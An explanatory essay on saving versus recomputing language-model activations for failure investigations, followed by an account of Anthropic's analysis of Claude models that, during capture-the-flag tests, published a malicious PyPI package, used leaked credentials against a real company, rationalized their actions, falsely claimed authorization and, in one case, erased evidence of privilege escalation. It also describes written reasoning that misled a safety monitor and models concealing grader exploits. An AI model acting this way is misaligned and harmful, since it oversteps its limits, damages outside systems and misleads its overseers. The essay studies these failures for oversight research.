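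| Compressed fingerprints | 0.8 MB | Whether a later run matches the original |
| One layer, at one token for each of 500 tool calls | 8 MB | Internal state just before each action |
| Top 20 scores for every token | 12 MB | Which alternatives came close |
| One layer, at every token | 1.6 GB | How one layer's state developed |
| Full KV cache | 33 GB | Keys and values for the whole context |
| One vector per layer, at every token | 131 GB | The main internal state throughout |

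In its main experiments on agents that use tools, *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) saves only one vector, from layer 20 at the token where the model decides on its next action. It uses that layer because the tool that turns the vector into a written description works only there. Choosing a layer this way is sensible when a tool already exists, but it ties the record to that tool. If someone later found that layer 50 was better at revealing confusion about file names, the saved vectors would not help.

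The paper also labels each vector by whether it came from the exact prompt the model received or from one that the software reconstructed from exported data. If the reconstruction differs from the original, the difference may produce an apparent signal in the activations. An investigator of the lost report could introduce such a difference by omitting the note on which folders the agent may write to.

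The top scores are easier to interpret than activations. For the lost report, they would show that the model gave report.txt a 73% chance and report_v2.txt 27%, so the failure was likely but far from certain. They wouldn't explain why report.txt was more likely. The table's figure assumes 6 bytes for each of the top 20 scores, or 120 bytes per token. Saving scores for the whole vocabulary would take far more space. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so 2-byte scores would take about 320 KB per token, almost as much as Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes per token.

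Fingerprints have a narrower purpose, which is to check a response by running the same tokens through the model again and comparing the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 256 bytes. That averages 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full vector in a model with a width of 4,096. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes, such as a provider storing the weights less precisely to save money. Their own fingerprint uses a random projection, which multiplies each vector by a fixed table of random numbers to make it much shorter. With only two output tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether the weights had been cut to 4 bits.

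Nobody can rebuild the full activations from such a fingerprint. The fingerprint can support a claim that a particular model version processed particular tokens, which is useful if the provider is later accused of rerunning the wrong version. But it cannot prove that the model wrote those tokens, because a dishonest provider could write a harmless transcript, run it through the model and save the matching fingerprints.

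Saving the seed makes this kind of forgery much harder. Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model on the recorded tokens, use the seed to repeat each random draw, and check whether it gives the same token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and most mismatches had only two or three plausible alternatives. An invented transcript would fail the check unless its author could find a harmless text that agreed with nearly every draw. Saving the seed adds almost nothing to the size of the record, but the check is less sensitive when the original and the rerun use different types of GPU. For one of the two models in the main comparison, this difference made it hard to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

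## Whether the state can be recomputed instead of saved

For a run of 100,000 tokens on Llama 3 70B, the activation vectors take about 131 GB and the token numbers take 0.4 MB. The main argument against saving the vectors is that the model computes them from its weights and context, so anyone who keeps both can recompute them later. A rerun also lets the investigator look at any layer, including ones nobody would have thought to save.

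The argument assumes that the investigator can still run the model with the exact weights and serving software, that the record contains the tokens the model received, that nothing else influenced the output, and that repeating the arithmetic gives nearly the same results.

To recompute the state, the investigator gives the model the whole recorded sequence as input, including the model's own output, and the server draws no new tokens. In the lost report example, the recomputed run always contains the command to delete report.txt, and it gives the activations that led up to it. Regenerating the response would require the same random choices, because the server draws every token afresh. If one draw comes out differently, the new token joins the context and the rest of the response may diverge, so the model might delete report_v2.txt instead. Recomputation is also faster than regeneration,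 because the server can process the recorded tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times.

### Whether the weights survive and can be run

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, but with a closed model, the investigator depends on the developer to keep the weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers internal versions only if they are "deployed for significant internal use", and Anthropic doesn't define "significant". It might not cover a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training) that misbehaved during one afternoon's test.

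The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described Anthropic's steps to preserve model weights as going beyond those of other labs. But Zvi also noted that the promise lasts only as long as the company does. Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it shuts down.

Failures during training are harder to recompute. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common practice of updating the weights while the model is still producing some of its longer responses. One transcript may then come from several sets of weights, and a developer would need all of them and a record of where in the transcript each came into use.

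Even if a developer keeps a model's weights, outsiders may not be able to use them. Requests to retired Claude models fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 3 is an exception because of its popularity, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models. OpenAI's customers can run models they have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) only until OpenAI deprecates the underlying model. A company that investigates its agent's failure a year later may therefore be unable to rerun the model, even if it has every transcript.

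Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a hypothetical example in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can examine the model's activations. The firm can replay only the parts of the system it controls, and an outside regulator may have to experiment on a substitute model. Providers also sometimes update a model without telling anyone, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version gave an answer as an unsolved problem. Even if the provider can recompute everything, others have to trust that it used the right version.

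The serving software matters as well. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that offered Moonshot's Kimi K2, in which some services were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on rough statistics about tool calls. If an agent had used one of those services, a rerun on the reference version could have misled an investigator about what went wrong. Anthropic's promise covers only weights, so an investigator would also need the company to have kept the software, its settings and any adapters.

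### Whether the record has the right tokens

A model usually receives text that the user doesn't see, such as a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers add to every conversation in their own apps. Ezell and colleagues describe how a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. Someone who had only the users' messages and Grok's replies could run them through the same weights and still miss the cause, because the activations computed without the system prompt would differ from the original ones.

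A missing instruction causes a much worse error than rounding does. Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the omission can affect everything that follows.

The harness can cause the same problem by shortening text. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't pass on all the error messages from the terminal. Suppose the harness saves the full terminal output in its log but sends the model only the last 50 lines. An investigator who reran the model on the full output might conclude that it had seen the crucial error and ignored it. Compaction can mislead an investigator in a similar way, because the full history may still be on disk even though the model worked from the shortened version.

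The safest approach is to save each request exactly as the server processed it, after the provider has added its own instructions. For 500 requests of up to 100,000 tokens each, that would take at most 200 MB, and far less if the software stored only what changed between requests.

Saving token IDs is also better than saving text. A model can write "report" as one token or as two, such as "rep" and "ort". Software that converts the saved text back into tokens normally chooses the single token. If the model wrote two, every later position then shifts by one. The training software *Miles v0.1* (2026) avoids this by passing on the exact tokens the model produced.

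### Whether anything else influenced the output

Adapters, steering, images and cache settings can change the activations without appearing among the tokens. Most are easy to record because the provider chose them and has them in a file.

Other influences are almost impossible to recreate. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which experts are chosen, and the provider is unlikely to have saved the whole batch. Hardware faults are even harder to recreate because no settings file lists them. If corrupted GPU memory had caused the agent to pick report.txt, a rerun on a working GPU would produce normal activations. The investigator might then search the model for a flaw it doesn't have.

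The fault could be found only by comparing the rerun with something saved from the original run, and the output tokens are sometimes enough. When Anthropic's servers wrongly inserted Thai characters into English answers, a rerun over the recorded tokens would probably have given those characters very low probabilities, which would have suggested a fault in the software that samples tokens. The lost report is a harder case because both file names were plausible. If a fault had raised the probability of report.txt from 30% to 73%, the rerun would give 30%, and an engineer could mistake the choice for slightly bad luck.

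### Why the arithmetic varies

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. This is why the order of additions mattered in the earlier example with 1.00 and 0.004.

When a GPU runs a language model, the order in which it adds numbers is fixed for a given batch size but often changes when the batch size does. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a common explanation for varying outputs, that the GPU adds its cores' results in an unpredictable order because the cores finish unpredictably, is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times in a row on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

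*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there are enough sums to keep both units busy without splitting any, so the GPU adds a + b + c + d from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 1.00, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, and the GPU keeps three significant digits. Splitting the sum gives 1.00 + 0.006, which rounds to 1.01. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding as it is added. The user can't control this, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

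Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The temperature was zero, the setting at which the server always takes the highest-scoring token. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After that, each new difference could change the rest of the response.

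A rounding difference changes the chosen token at zero temperature only if it is larger than the gap between the top two candidates. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied with batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition math problems on two GPUs, the average standard deviation was about 0.33 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.07 points in FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision.

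In the lost report example, a shift of that size might lower the probability of report.txt from 73% to 72.7%, and with the same seed, the agent would choose the other file in only about 0.3% of cases. But a long run has thousands of draws, and at least one of them is likely to change. This is why regenerating a long transcript often fails even when recomputing its activations works well.

Recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals because of rounding, even on the same GPU with no other customers. The original server produced the output one token at a time, using the KV cache, while the rerun processes many tokens together. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the two give identical results only if the software adds numbers in the same order in both cases, which ordinary software often doesn't do.

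A quick test may miss these differences. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), batch effects disturbed about 55% of one model's steps at one sequence length and none at another. A provider that tested only a few short transcripts might wrongly conclude that recomputation is exact.

### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab solved the batch problem by rewriting the relevant GPU functions to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

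Later measurements vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34% for a version in SGLang, another program for running models. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models with SGLang's deterministic mode, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. A single request that needs exact repetition can slow down every other request in the batch, and in a test from *LLM-42* (2026), one such request reduced the whole server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly limit deterministic methods to debugging and verification.

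CoRun is faster than batch-invariant code because it keeps the fast GPU functions and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt separately, and during generation it fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries to keep the batch size constant. In one example, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant code, and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun also keeps a random state for each request, because a request that moved to another place in the batch could otherwise get a different random number.

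With the prompt and the seed, an investigator could use CoRun to regenerate a response exactly and collect the activations at each step. CoRun guarantees an exact match only if the type of hardware, software version, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes one of these restrictions with GPU functions that give identical results however many GPUs share the model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further by replacing floating-point numbers with integers, which add up to the same total in any order. In its tests on two mixture-of-experts models, each model selected the same experts on every type of system tried.

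Providers have to adopt these methods before a failure, because a deterministic rerun can't reproduce the rounding of a request that ran on an ordinary server in an unknown batch. The overhead on every request is hard to justify just to investigate rare failures, especially for models in which small rounding errors stay small.

### When rounding changes the expert

In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding error can change which experts process a token. In each layer, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another, even though the weights are the same. Experts 7 and 8 may have had almost equal scores, but they do different calculations, so the layer's output can change noticeably.

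Ma and colleagues ran an experiment very close to a test of recomputation. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang, which produced about 20 million tokens, and then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability changed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in Qwen3-8B, a model without separate experts.

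The test may overstate the problem for an investigator who has the original serving software, because SGLang and Megatron do the arithmetic differently. But many investigators will use different software, since production servers aren't designed for studying activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's library, which is popular with researchers, changed the results much more than running vLLM on a different GPU. For the same Qwen model, the difference between Hugging Face's library and vLLM was about as large as the effect of storing the KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16.

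Ma and colleagues recorded which experts SGLang chose and made Megatron use the same ones. This cut the average difference between the two systems' probabilities (their KL divergence) from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for Qwen3-8B. The remaining difference comes from ordinary rounding. They wanted to make training more stable, so they compared probabilities and didn't check whether an analyst would interpret the recomputed activations differently.

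A record of the experts is small. With 4 bytes for each choice, as in *Miles v0.1*, its size is

Routing bytes = 4 × (tokens − 1) × layers × experts chosen per layer

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and chooses 8 of 128 experts in each:

4 × 99,999 × 48 × 8 ≈ 154 MB

The activation vectors for the same run would take about 20 GB. An expert's number fits in one byte, so a provider could reduce the routing record to 38 MB.

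Nobody can reliably work out from the output probabilities which experts the model used. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that two different sets of experts can give exactly the same probabilities. The proof assumes that two experts produce identical outputs for a token, which is probably rare. Still, a rerun that matches the original probabilities may have used different experts.

### Checking a rerun against the original

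Because exact matches are rare, an investigator needs a way to tell harmless rounding from a wrong model or setting. When Karvonen and colleagues' seed check gives a different token, it also measures how far the recorded token was from winning:

d = (z_r + T × g_r) − (z_c + T × g_c)

Here c is the recorded token and r is the token chosen in the rerun. As before, z is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature. If the tokens match, d is zero. In the earlier sampling example, report.txt had a total of 2.3 and report_v2.txt had 1.9. If the transcript showed that the agent had chosen report_v2.txt, d would be 0.4. Rounding should normally cause a mismatch only when the totals are almost equal, so a difference of 0.4 would be suspicious.

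One token is rarely enough to be sure, so the method averages d over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested it with thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest samples. They needed about 300 output tokens to detect weights cut to 4 bits. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000, because a slightly wrong setup often still produces more than 95% of the same tokens. If the agent in the lost report example wrote only 300 tokens, as it might have, the check could show that the provider had used 4-bit weights but would probably miss an 8-bit cache.

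Without the seed, an investigator can still check how improbable the recorded tokens were on average. Detecting some faults this way takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens as it would with the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat the check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

Activation fingerprints work better for short outputs because they can reveal a difference even when the tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected an 8-bit cache from about 4 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and 16 to 20 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the hardest case, where the original and the rerun used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach high accuracy, or about 0.7 MB for 100,000 tokens. TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token.

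A false alarm rate of 1% is acceptable when a provider can follow up with a longer test. It is a bigger problem when the only evidence is one short transcript and the result may be used to assign blame. Cryptographic proofs would give much stronger assurance, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

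### When to save activations anyway

If the weights are likely to disappear, saving them usually makes more sense than saving activations. The weights of Llama 3 70B take 140 GB, only slightly more than the activation vectors for one long run, and an investigator can use them to recompute any number of runs. Training is the main exception, because saving the weights after each of 1,000 updates would take 140 TB. A developer might reasonably save the activations for a few worrying transcripts instead.

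Missing tokens don't justify saving activations either, because tokens are much smaller and easier to interpret. Recording which experts were chosen solves most of the rounding problem in mixture-of-experts models, and other models seldom need any extra record to handle rounding.

The best reason to save activations is that something unrecorded may have affected the run, such as a hardware fault, a server bug or other requests in the batch. Recomputation can't recover these effects, and the provider usually won't know about them in time to record them separately. The provider doesn't need to save all 131 GB, though. For the lost report, a fingerprint of the whole run would take less than 1 MB, and one full vector from just before the deletion command would take 16 KB. If the rerun matched both, the investigator could recompute the other layers with some confidence. Otherwise, the saved vector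 would be direct evidence of what the model had computed before it deleted the file.

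## What internal activations add to a transcript

An investigator with a full transcript of a failure may also be able to recover the activations behind it. The best public test of whether those activations are worth examining is Anthropic's investigation of Claude models that broke into real computer systems. Anthropic explained the same runs twice in 2026, first from the models' written reasoning and later with several other methods. The second explanation contradicted the first.

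The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain Python package. It found that no such package existed and published a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

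### The July explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, which led them to treat the systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

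Mythos 5's chain of thought fits that explanation. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then dismissed this concern. It concluded that the environment was staged because it didn't recognize the organizations that had issued the sites' security certificates and the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors.

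Outside critics objected that a chain of thought is weak evidence of what a model believes. They also found the reasoning suspiciously convenient, because a date of 2026 is a poor reason to conclude that the internet is fake, and that conclusion gave the model an excuse to continue the task. One critic asked whether Anthropic had examined the activations, or had inserted doubts into the reasoning to see whether the attack would stop. Another warned that activations might confirm the stated belief without excusing the model, because it could have talked itself into really holding that belief.

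Earlier research supports the first objection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarizes experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in their reasoning. In other experiments, researchers cut the reasoning short or added errors to it, and the final answer often stayed the same. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which it can do without accurately describing how it got there.

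In September, Anthropic withdrew its explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, a model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behavior, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing it doesn't always help. In another of the break-ins, by an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

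### Asking the model about its situation

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model clearly described a new result as a sign of the real internet for only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the result as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

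The two percentages measure slightly different things. The copies had to answer a direct question, while any comment from the original model was unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access and gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The test shows that the context strongly affected how the model interpreted evidence, but not how much of that effect was unreasonable.

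Anthropic also asked the model follow-up questions at many points in the run. It cut off the transcript at each one, added a question from a user, and had the model answer. Since the model has no memory beyond its context, this closely imitates interrupting the original run.

Around action 70 of 1,881, when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, only about 15% did. The rate also changed after each compaction of the context. After the first, around action 870, it fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, around action 1690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. Compaction adds no evidence about the outside world, so these changes probably came from what the shortened contexts kept or left out. To check, an investigator would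 need the context from before and after each compaction.

Some answers depended on who the model was told would read them. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then dismissed this as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

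The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, claimed in 75% of answers that it had authorization. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not. The follow-up answers alone can't show whether the model had known this all along or first considered it because of the question.

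### Resampling edited transcripts

Resampling lets an investigator test what led to a harmful action rather than ask about the model's motives. The investigator chooses a point in the transcript, edits something before it, and runs the model many times from there. If the harmful action becomes much rarer than in runs without the edit, whatever the investigator changed probably contributed to it. For the lost report, an investigator could add modification dates to the folder listing. If the agent then deleted the right file nearly every time, the missing dates would partly explain the loss.

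Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information, to some runs, and signs that it was fake to others. At action 67, the signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the signs had little effect on its actions. About 45% of runs from action 67 went ahead with actions outside the test environment, whichever signs Anthropic added. Between 74% and 89% of runs from action 58 did so.

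This is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have attacked less often when it began to doubt that. Belief still had some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

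The timing of reminders also affected whether the model stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because its recent context is full of that activity.

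Resampling also changed the interpretation of the research model's run. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model recognized a real company and stopped attacking it. But when Anthropic restarted the model at that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome may have been lucky, though the model might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

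1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions were independent. If they were closely linked, a model that failed to stop once might continue indefinitely.

Resampling showed that Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it had been given a reason to think the attack was forbidden than on whether the company was real. A registration record showing that the target was a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two-thirds of runs. A notice forbidding access cut the rate from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero.

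These experiments have weaknesses. An inserted line may look artificial, and in the longer runs another Claude model had to invent the tool results. Everything before the restart point stays in the context, including earlier misbehavior, which may make further misbehavior more likely. Other models classified most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

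### Two ways to read activations

Anthropic then looked for signs that the models' internal state didn't match what they had written. One of its tools was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. During training, the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. If h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average vector, the score over many examples is

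1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalize it for drifting too far from their style. The verbalizer still invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighboring tokens.

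The second tool, the template lens, is simpler. It measures how similar an activation is to the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model's state is like its usual state before that word, but it doesn't show what the model was unsure about. Anthropic takes a result more seriously when both tools indicate the same concept.

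### What the activations contributed

The template lens showed slight signs that Mythos 5 doubted its environment was simulated. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Similarly, of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had an NLA explanation suggesting that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text questioned the simulation.

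The word "real" is ambiguous, however. When Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, the NLA explanation described a real checkout page that had just loaded. That could mean the model knew it was on the internet, or only that the page worked. Knowing how often the NLA produces such descriptions when the environment really is simulated would help, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

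Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted an answer only if at least ten of its tokens produced such explanations in at least three of five NLA samples. It acknowledges that the NLA may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

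For the research model, Anthropic checked whether the signal was spurious. It appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway. It never appeared reliably in answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because an answer in which the model stops wouldn't need to include an argument for continuing.

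Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 activation results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. It would probably have reached the same main conclusions without them, since the isolated tool results and follow-up questions had already revealed the biased reasoning, and resampling had shown that doubt had little effect on the model's actions. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is surprising after the July mistake. The resampling results seem more informative about causes, since they show what the model did when the evidence changed.

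Anthropic doesn't say whether it saved the activations during the original runs or recomputed them later. It describes applying the NLA to transcripts, which suggests that it recomputed the activations. Those for the follow-up answers can't come from the original runs, because Anthropic generated those answers during the investigation. None of its findings appear to require activations saved during the original runs.

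### Why activations may matter more in future

The Mythos 5 transcript contained a lot of reasoning for investigators to examine. Activations should be more useful when a model writes less about what it is doing or leaves out the part that matters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned suspecting a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The NLA found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In 7 of those 10, the models never mentioned being tested.

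Nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates of awareness in all eleven evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction. The NLA still missed some obvious cases. Across the whole blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the models wrote about it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

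Activations could also help distinguish actions that look the same in a transcript. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the model's activations represented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. A log might show only that the model had deleted some files, which could equally have been tidying up.

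Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. NLA explanations of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model's internal state distinguished the invention from a real result. The results varied too much between training runs for this test to be used to compare versions of the NLA.

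Models can also work out an answer before they write any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) decodes the activations of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, into words. Researchers told the model to reason step by step. For questions that required looking up a fact, the correct answer was already the top decoded word before the reasoning began in 89–92% of cases. For questions that needed several steps, this happened in 39–63% of cases. The model solved puzzles about putting things in order only as it wrote the final steps. If models work out more of their answers before writing, their written reasoning will explain less of what they do.

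In such cases, an NLA may have an advantage over a follow-up question. When asked, a model can draw conclusions from its whole context that it hadn't drawn during the run, and it may also lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer is less able to add new conclusions because it receives only one activation, and that it may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't.

### Why they can't yet establish a cause

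Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's training scores explanations on the wrong criterion, which is how well the activation can be rebuilt from them. They imagine an explanation that says an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second, which is the one an investigator cares about, could be false without lowering the score much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about its reasoning.

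The lack of an independent check is most serious for hidden motives. An investigator can compare an NLA's claim about the prompt with the transcript, but has no record of what the model privately believed. Šekrst and Geld point out that these are the cases for which people most want the tool. NLA explanations can still be useful as leads, but this criticism rules out treating one as proof of a model's motives.

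Bazzani and Mossing tested causal claims more directly. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer showed that the square had influenced the model. Another model then had to detect this influence from an NLA explanation alone. Performance stopped improving after 100 of the 500 training steps, and changes to the NLA that helped on most other tests didn't help here. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

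*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with a broader test. A predictor model had to judge whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. For both models tested, the predictor was no more accurate with any of three activation tools than with the transcript alone. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help. The NLA outputs usually mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behavior, but when the edit did change the behavior, they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

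The same kinds of tools did help in audits of models that researchers had trained to have a specific quirk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate a model trained to exploit errors in its grading system and to conceal that it did so. With an NLA, the agent could sometimes identify the underlying cause without seeing any training data. This may be because a deliberately hidden quirk can show up in activations but not in the transcript, while in ordinary cases the transcript already contains most of the useful clues.

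Researchers can test an activation's causal role by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit". They edited the NLA explanation to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", but it produced the intended rhyme only about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often.

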